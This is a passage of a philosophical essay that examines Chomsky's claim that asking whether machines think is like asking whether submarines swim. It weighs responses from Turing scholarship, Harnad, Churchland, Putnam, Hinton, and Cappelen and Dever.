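So the performance claim is as secure as such a claim can be. For Chomsky, whether to say that the programs discovered or understood the proof would still be a decision about words. The proof doesn't answer the explanatory question, because it is about polynomials and doesn't describe how it was found. The same is true of human proofs, since we can check a theorem in Euclid without learning how he found it.

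The style of a proof isn't much of a guide either. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP seem to use an elaborate kind of compression and then finish with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. He calls diagonalization the oldest trick in the book. A month earlier, in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had described a construction in another AI proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture, as "alien craziness". Neither a familiar technique nor a strange construction shows whether a program searched for a proof as a mathematician would. A record of its failed attempts might be better evidence.

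The proof of VP ≠ VNP counts more strongly against what Chomsky said in 2023 about performance. He told Marusca that the output of such systems was "high-tech plagiarism", but there was no earlier proof of VP ≠ VNP to plagiarise. Chomsky and colleagues had also written that the programs cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible, and that being able to say what could not be the case is part of the mark of true intelligence. VP ≠ VNP is a statement that something cannot be done by any method, and programs have now proved it. Chomsky and his colleagues could reply that they meant causal explanations, like the one about gravity and the apple, and that a theorem has no causes. They could also grant that some programs now have true intelligence in their sense. Chomsky's comparison suggests that they would do better to stop using the phrase "true intelligence".

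### Guessing the next word

Chomsky makes a factual claim when he says that the programs find statistical regularities in order to guess the next word, but the claim is incomplete. Jones and Bergen describe language models as learning both from the statistics of text and from reinforcement learning, in which the program produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the training process adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way still writes one word after another, but the training no longer favours the word most likely to come next in the text it learned from. Saying that such a model wrote a proof by producing next words is true but explains little, like saying that Turing wrote his paper by moving a pen.

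A more accurate account of how language models work makes no difference to Chomsky's answer about whether they think. Whatever the mechanism, he can still reply that calling it thinking is a choice about words, like saying that submarines swim. But his claim that the programs teach us nothing about people depends on his view of what the programs do, so he would have to defend it again for each new kind of program.

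### AlphaGo and methodological dualism

The political scientist Vincent Carchidi has applied the comparison to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and newspapers in China and the United States discussed what the result meant for being human. In *Do submarines swim?*, Carchidi (2022) asks why people were so ready to describe AlphaGo in human terms. He blames methodological dualism, Chomsky's name for studying the mind by standards that nobody would impose on the rest of nature. For example, many scholars insist that a child must get its language entirely from outside, though nobody insists that a dog must have learned its keen sense of smell or that a child needs data on immunology to grow an immune system.

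Carchidi argues that people are unwilling to find the mind puzzling in the way that physicists had to learn to find motion puzzling. They therefore judge the study of the mind by a special and arbitrary standard, which leads them to overlook the mind's inborn structure and to underrate it. As a result, Carchidi argues, they can't recognise what is distinctive about human intelligence, and so they credit programs with it. They end up mistaking AlphaGo's victories for human strategy and expecting the same methods to match the human intellect in general.

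The argument is weakest where it attributes loose talk to bad theories. People can say that a car refuses to start without holding a mistaken view of language learning. Carchidi admits that he can give only a general indication that methodological dualism is involved. He also can't explain why the chess champion Garry Kasparov saw something human in a move by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, while other observers responded to its victory by raising the standard for intelligence.

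Carchidi's criticism of DeepMind's own claims is stronger. DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, began as a blank slate and learned by playing against itself. Drawing on the psychologist Gary Marcus, Carchidi points out that DeepMind had given it the rules of Go, a method of searching through possible moves, and algorithms for recognising reflected and rotated positions. The blank-slate claim is about how the program works, so we can correct it without deciding whether the program thinks.

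According to Carchidi, people most overlook the feature of ordinary conversation that led Descartes to make an exception of the mind. Chomsky calls it the creative aspect of language use, meaning that what people say is new and fits the occasion, but is neither forced on them nor random. AlphaGo could play only Go, and only on a standard board, whereas two people without a set could draw a grid and use pebbles. Carchidi was writing before ChatGPT came out, and the contrast is less sharp with chatbots, which can talk about almost anything appropriately enough to pass for people. The remaining question is whether chatbots have the same freedom from both cause and chance. But Carchidi follows Chomsky in thinking that science will probably never explain this freedom, and it is hard to see what experiment could show that a chatbot lacks it.

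Carchidi has the same difficulty as Chomsky and his co-authors had in the *New York Times*. He endorses the view that AlphaGo does not strategise, and shortly afterwards quotes Chomsky on submarines to show that arguing over whether AlphaGo can learn or strategise is idle. The denial makes sense if it means that AlphaGo doesn't choose its moves as Lee does, and the facts about its built-in structure support that. But this compares a program with a person, and Carchidi ends by advising people who study AI to resist such comparisons. An engineer could take this advice, but Chomsky could not, because he is interested in what a program might teach us about people, and finding that out requires comparing the two.

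## How have critics answered, and do their answers succeed?

Few of Chomsky's critics have addressed the submarine comparison directly. A blogger in 2013 and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and 2024 answered him by name. The others were writing about Turing, robots or chatbots, and their views conflict with the comparison whether or not they had it in mind.

### Did Chomsky misread Turing?

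The blog post *Fair play for machines* (2013) replies to an interview in which Chomsky quoted Turing's remark that "Can machines think?" is too meaningless to discuss. The blogger accuses Chomsky of misreading Turing as a pessimist about artificial intelligence. In the blogger's view, Turing cared a great deal about thinking machines, and called the question meaningless because it brings in confused metaphysical beliefs that keep people from judging machines impartially.

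The main evidence is Turing's 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. In it he imagined a critic who points out that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every provable formula from the unprovable ones. A machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods and eventually find one. Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Engineers could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and we give them another chance. The blogger reads the typed messages in the imitation game as another way to ensure fair play, because a judge who could see the computer would hold it to a harsher standard.

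Daniel Estrada of the New Jersey Institute of Technology developed this reading at more length. Estrada (2018) admits in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* that calling a standard unfair does not imply that the machine can think. Chomsky could therefore accept fair play in full. Someone who finds it idle to ask whether submarines swim can still insist on measuring the speed of submarines and fish in the same way.

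The blogger goes further, arguing that we should treat IBM's program Watson as intelligent because it beat Ken Jennings in a fair game of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and everybody judges Jennings intelligent for being so good at it. But people who admire Jennings's answers assume that he could also discuss the game afterwards. Judging Watson by the same standard would mean requiring it to do that too.

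Archival work gives the objection better support. In 1950 one dictionary definition contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will, and a participant in seminars that Turing had attended at Manchester soon quoted it against him. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that Turing set out to change the meanings of both "machine" and "thinking", and wanted to detach "thinking" from the human species, much as "universe" had been detached from the Earth. In a letter of about June 1951 to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, Turing wrote that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. He added that a successful machine would not be a man but would "just be another species of the thinking genus".

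Turing would hardly have written that if he had thought the word didn't matter. Chomsky says that no empirical or conceptual issue arises if speakers change how they use it, but Turing thought he had reasons for the change. According to Estrada, the main one was that the brain is a machine that thinks and a digital computer can do the work of any other machine, so a digital computer can think.

In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot cites a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing's properties. Two people may judge the same machine differently because one has worked out its rules. Turing then described an experiment he had tried in a rougher form. A weak chess player in one room plays either another weak player or a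 "paper machine" (a set of instructions that a person carries out by hand), and may find it hard to tell which.

Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, there is no fact about whether something is intelligent apart from how observers respond to it. This brings Turing close to Chomsky, since taking the machine apart would not settle whether it is intelligent. But observers don't decide how to respond, any more than people decide to find a joke funny, and an experimenter can find out whether a chess opponent has taken them in. Proudfoot's conclusion is also stronger than the passage she quotes, because "as much" gives the machine's own properties an equal role.

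Chomsky hedged his reading of Turing with a "Perhaps" and a "seems" in his essay, whatever he said in the interview. The objection partly succeeds as history, because Turing thought the change in usage was worth arguing for and Chomsky leaves that out. It doesn't weaken the comparison with submarines, whose merit doesn't depend on what Turing wrote.

### A state that is there or is not

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad annotated Turing's paper line by line in *The Annotation Game* (Harnad, 2008), which appears in the same volume as Chomsky's essay. He objects to Turing rather than Chomsky, but his objection concerns a central point of the comparison. Where Turing calls the question of whether machines can think meaningless, Harnad wrote, "It is not meaningless, it is merely undecidable".

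Harnad says that we use "think" to mean partly what thinkers can do and how they do it, and partly what thinking feels like. A good enough test would show what a machine can do. Harnad's test is much harder than Turing's because the machine would have to be a robot that nobody could tell from a person by anything it did, for a lifetime if need be. If engineers built such a robot and understood how it worked, they would also have a theory of how thinkers do what they do. They still would not know whether the robot felt anything, because only the robot could know that. Harnad considers this the old problem of other minds, which we also face with other people.

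Harnad also gives a reason to doubt Estrada's syllogism. A computer can simulate an airplane in any amount of detail without flying, and Harnad sees no reason to believe that a simulated robot in a simulated world is really thinking. Chomsky can agree about the airplane, since "fly" already has a settled use there and we can see that the real airplane is in the air and the computer is not.

Chomsky's best reply is to grant that a machine either feels something or doesn't, but deny that this settles the use of "think". Suppose a woman gives up on a crossword clue at night and wakes with the answer. She felt nothing in her sleep, yet something in her solved the clue. Speakers who agree on both points may still disagree about whether she was thinking about it while she slept. Harnad himself says that "demoting" the word to mean only information processing could make Turing's forecast come true,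 though he regrets the change.

It is also unclear whether we can define thinking by pointing to the experience, as Harnad supposes. Wittgenstein mocked this method with his example of staring at the last move of a chess game. Turing tried it once, half in jest, on BBC radio in 1952. Proudfoot reports him saying that if he had to define thinking, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

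Harnad's objection to the submarine comparison succeeds for pain and worry. Once we know everything about how a submarine moves, we have nothing left to find out about whether it swims, but we might know everything about how a robot works and still be unsure whether it was in pain. Chomsky's list of idle questions includes whether robots can worry about the future, and worrying is at least partly a feeling. He might answer that a question nobody can settle is as idle as one with no answer. But someone who shuts down a suffering machine, believing it feels nothing, has made a mistake even if nobody ever discovers it, whereas someone who says that submarines swim has not. The objection succeeds for thinking only to the extent that we use "think" for something felt.

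### Urea and Château Latour

The chapter after Chomsky's is *On the Nature of Intelligence*, by the philosopher Paul Churchland. Churchland never mentions Chomsky, but he wants us to discover what intelligence is, which Chomsky says we can't do. He thinks decades of arguing over the imitation game have distracted people from trying.

Churchland draws an analogy with squaring, which pairs 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on without end. Nobody could write out the whole list, but a finite rule, multiplying a number by itself, produces any line of it. Churchland suggests that a person's sensible responses to circumstances also form an endless list, which the brain generates by some finite procedure. A conversation samples only a few lines, so it can never prove that a machine has the right list. If neuroscientists found the brain's procedure, they could examine the inside of a new candidate to see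 whether it worked in the same way.

Churchland then asks whether a machine would need only to produce the same list as we do or to produce it by the same procedure. The two long-division programs that both print 172 produce the same list by different procedures. Churchland is "inclined" to require the same procedure. He argues that no two people respond alike to everything, and that their shared machinery unites them. He describes this machinery crudely as coding things in vectors (rows of numbers) and transforming these by matrix multiplication.

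Since Churchland wrote, engineers have built large language models out of the kind of machinery he described. A crude description of that machinery fits these models, but it also fits a small network that reads handwritten postcodes. Churchland would need a finer description to exclude the postcode reader, and nothing about the brain settles how fine it should be. Chomsky could therefore fairly say that the theorist is making a decision.

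But chemists made this kind of decision about artificial urea, and they didn't make it arbitrarily. In *Philosophical Foundations*, Russell and Norvig compare the urea with Dennett's example of a wine chemically indistinguishable from Château Latour, which would not be Château Latour because it wasn't made in the right place in the right way. Artificial sweeteners are sweeteners, but artificial flowers aren't flowers.

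Russell and Norvig's view that convention decides such cases helps Chomsky, but "convention" is too weak a word for the case of synthetic urea. Once we know what a word is for, a discovery may leave only one sensible way to use it. Chemists use the word "urea" to predict how a substance will react, so a chemist who refused to apply it to the synthetic substance would have had to believe in a difference that no experiment could find. A wine merchant can still refuse to call a copy Château Latour, because that name guarantees where a bottle came from.

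Chomsky can still reply that "think" is an everyday word, not a scientific term, and Churchland has so far described a research programme rather than an answer. But the history of "acid" suggests that "think" could become a scientific term, so the reply doesn't support the claim that no discovery could ever settle the question.

### Good and bad decisions

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam reached something like Chomsky's position about thirty years before him. Putnam (1964) argued in *Robots* that whether a robot is conscious calls for a decision and not a discovery. But unlike Chomsky, he thought the question mattered, and he called it the problem of the "civil rights of robots". Robots might one day claim to be alive and conscious, perhaps sooner than anyone expected, and by then philosophers' prejudices could have hardened into political attitudes.

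Putnam imagined a robot called Oscar that obeys the same psychological laws as people, though its parts are quite different. He rejected the usual arguments that Oscar could not be conscious. One was that a robot only plays behaviour as a phonograph plays music, so when we laugh at its joke we are enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam replied that Oscar learns, so the programmer invented a system that could one day make jokes, not the joke itself. Another was that Oscar has no character of his own because an engineer could reprogram him. Putnam answered that a surgeon with advanced enough science could do the same to a criminal, who would still be a person if he could still learn and change. These arguments rely on robots being artefacts whose makers fixed their behaviour in advance. If we discovered that we were artefacts of that kind, the same arguments would show that we had never been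 conscious.

The arguments that Oscar is conscious were no more successful. Materialists said, much as Priestley had, that consciousness is a property of matter at a certain stage of organisation. But if seeing red goes with one physical state in people and another in Oscar, the sensation could be the human state alone, or it could be being in either state. Putnam complained that nobody who identified sensations with physical states had told him how to decide, and Churchland's choice between lists and procedures raises much the same difficulty.

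A decision can matter, and arguments about it can be good or bad. A parliament debating the age of adulthood doesn't expect a biologist to find the answer, yet eighteen is a better choice than five. Chomsky should have anticipated this objection, since he quotes Locke's remark that "person" is a legal term, and lawyers regularly argue about how to apply legal terms.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) claim in *Going Whole Hog* that whether AI systems are agents with beliefs and goals of their own has major implications for legal personhood, liability and regulation. Chomsky's best answer is that we can address these legal questions one at a time without asking whether machines think. For example, when San Francisco restricted delivery robots on its sidewalks in 2017, lawmakers talked about safety and the priority of pedestrians. Estrada favours rights for such robots because he thinks granting them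 would encourage an alignment of interests between humans and machines, and his case doesn't depend on the robots being persons.

This answer works for sidewalks, and probably for who pays when a robot knocks somebody down, but less well for moral standing. If we ought to spare a machine because it can suffer, we need to know whether it can, which is Harnad's question again. The objection refutes Chomsky's claim that asking whether machines think is "idle", but not his claim that the answer is a matter of decision, which Putnam accepted.

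### Understanding as a matter of fact

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, takes it as fact that large language models understand. In an interview on 8 October 2024, collected in the blog post *Hinton on Chomsky* (2024), he said that a whole school of linguistics descended from Chomsky considers it "complete nonsense to say that these things understand" and believes the models don't process language as we do. He said the school is wrong because neural networks now process language much better than anything the school has produced.

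That criticism may fairly describe some of Chomsky's followers and his own harsher statements of 2023. It doesn't describe his submarine comparison, which leaves people free to say that the programs understand. Hinton's evidence is also about performance and leaves the explanatory question open.

Hinton has a better argument about learning. In April 2024 he said that big networks had learned language from random starting weights and a lot of data, with no innate structure. If so, this refutes anyone who claimed that learning a language requires innate knowledge of grammar. It doesn't show that children learn without such knowledge, since they hear far less language than the networks are trained on. In 2023 Hinton had compared Chomsky to a man who wants to know why cars have three wheels or four but never five, and takes no interest in the engine. He meant that Chomsky neglected meaning. The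 comparison is odd in this dispute, because Chomsky's own objection to chatbots is about how language works internally. He argues that even a chatbot that uses language well may not help explain how people do.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They first respond to writers such as Cal Newport and Gary Marcus, who dismiss chatbots as mere pattern-matching or autocomplete. They reply that a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but nobody concludes that it is *just* that. This point counts against Chomsky's habit of inferring what the programs lack from how they work.

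Cappelen and Dever's own argument has two premises. The first is a set of observations, such as that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. The second is that mental features are connected, so that having some means having others. Whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions need intentions, and intentions involve goals. They think we can conclude that ChatGPT has a mind without first looking inside the program, just as we decide that a friend has one without examining her neurons.

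Chomsky could reply that stretching a word can remove some of its usual implications. In the ordinary English sense, anything that swims moves parts of its body, and so has a body. If English speakers started saying that submarines swim, it wouldn't follow that submarines had bodies with moving parts, because the stretched word would no longer imply this. The same may have happened when people began to say that ChatGPT "understands". Sceptics will deny that anybody has observed it understanding in the full sense, and if people use the word in a stretched sense, its usual implications no longer follow.

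Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to denying that people speak loosely, metaphorically or in pretence when they say that ChatGPT understands questions. If they are right, Chomsky's own account implies that it does understand them. He holds that airplanes fly because English speakers say so and mean it, so he cannot consistently accept "airplanes fly" as true while dismissing "ChatGPT understands questions" as mere terminology. He could still deny that we learn anything from the second sentence about how people understand questions. He could also point out that it leaves open whether the program feels anything, a subject that Cappelen and Dever deliberately set aside.

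Rapaport, who had earlier reviewed Shieber's anthology, lays the whole dispute out as three claims that cannot all be true. In the version that Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, gives, they are:

1. Whatever passes the Turing test can think.
2. Current large language models pass it.
3. Those models are "stochastic parrots", which stitch words together by probability and do not think.

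Anyone who accepts two of these three claims has to reject the third. Chomsky would say that only the second is entirely factual, and that the other two conflict in the same way as "submarines swim" and "submarines don't swim", because the speakers have chosen different senses of a word. Rapaport tries to resolve the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of judge. A model has passed the test for ordinary users, whom he calls credulous, because they can't tell its output from a person's or don't try. It has failed for incredulous experts, who probe for abilities it lacks. The later experiments by Jones and Bergen strengthen the second claim for ordinary judges.

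Rapaport also notices that Turing forecast two changes, one in "the use of words" and one in "general educated opinion". The first can happen without the second, since people may speak of chatbots as thinking while experts still deny that they do. Chomsky's comparison has trouble with the second change, because an opinion can be mistaken in a way that a use of words cannot. Rapaport thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a model to be intelligent. A program that passes medical examinations may still give bad medical advice, and people who take it for an intelligent adviser are more likely to follow that advice. This is a reason to be careful about calling a program intelligent, whether or not there is a fact about whether it thinks.
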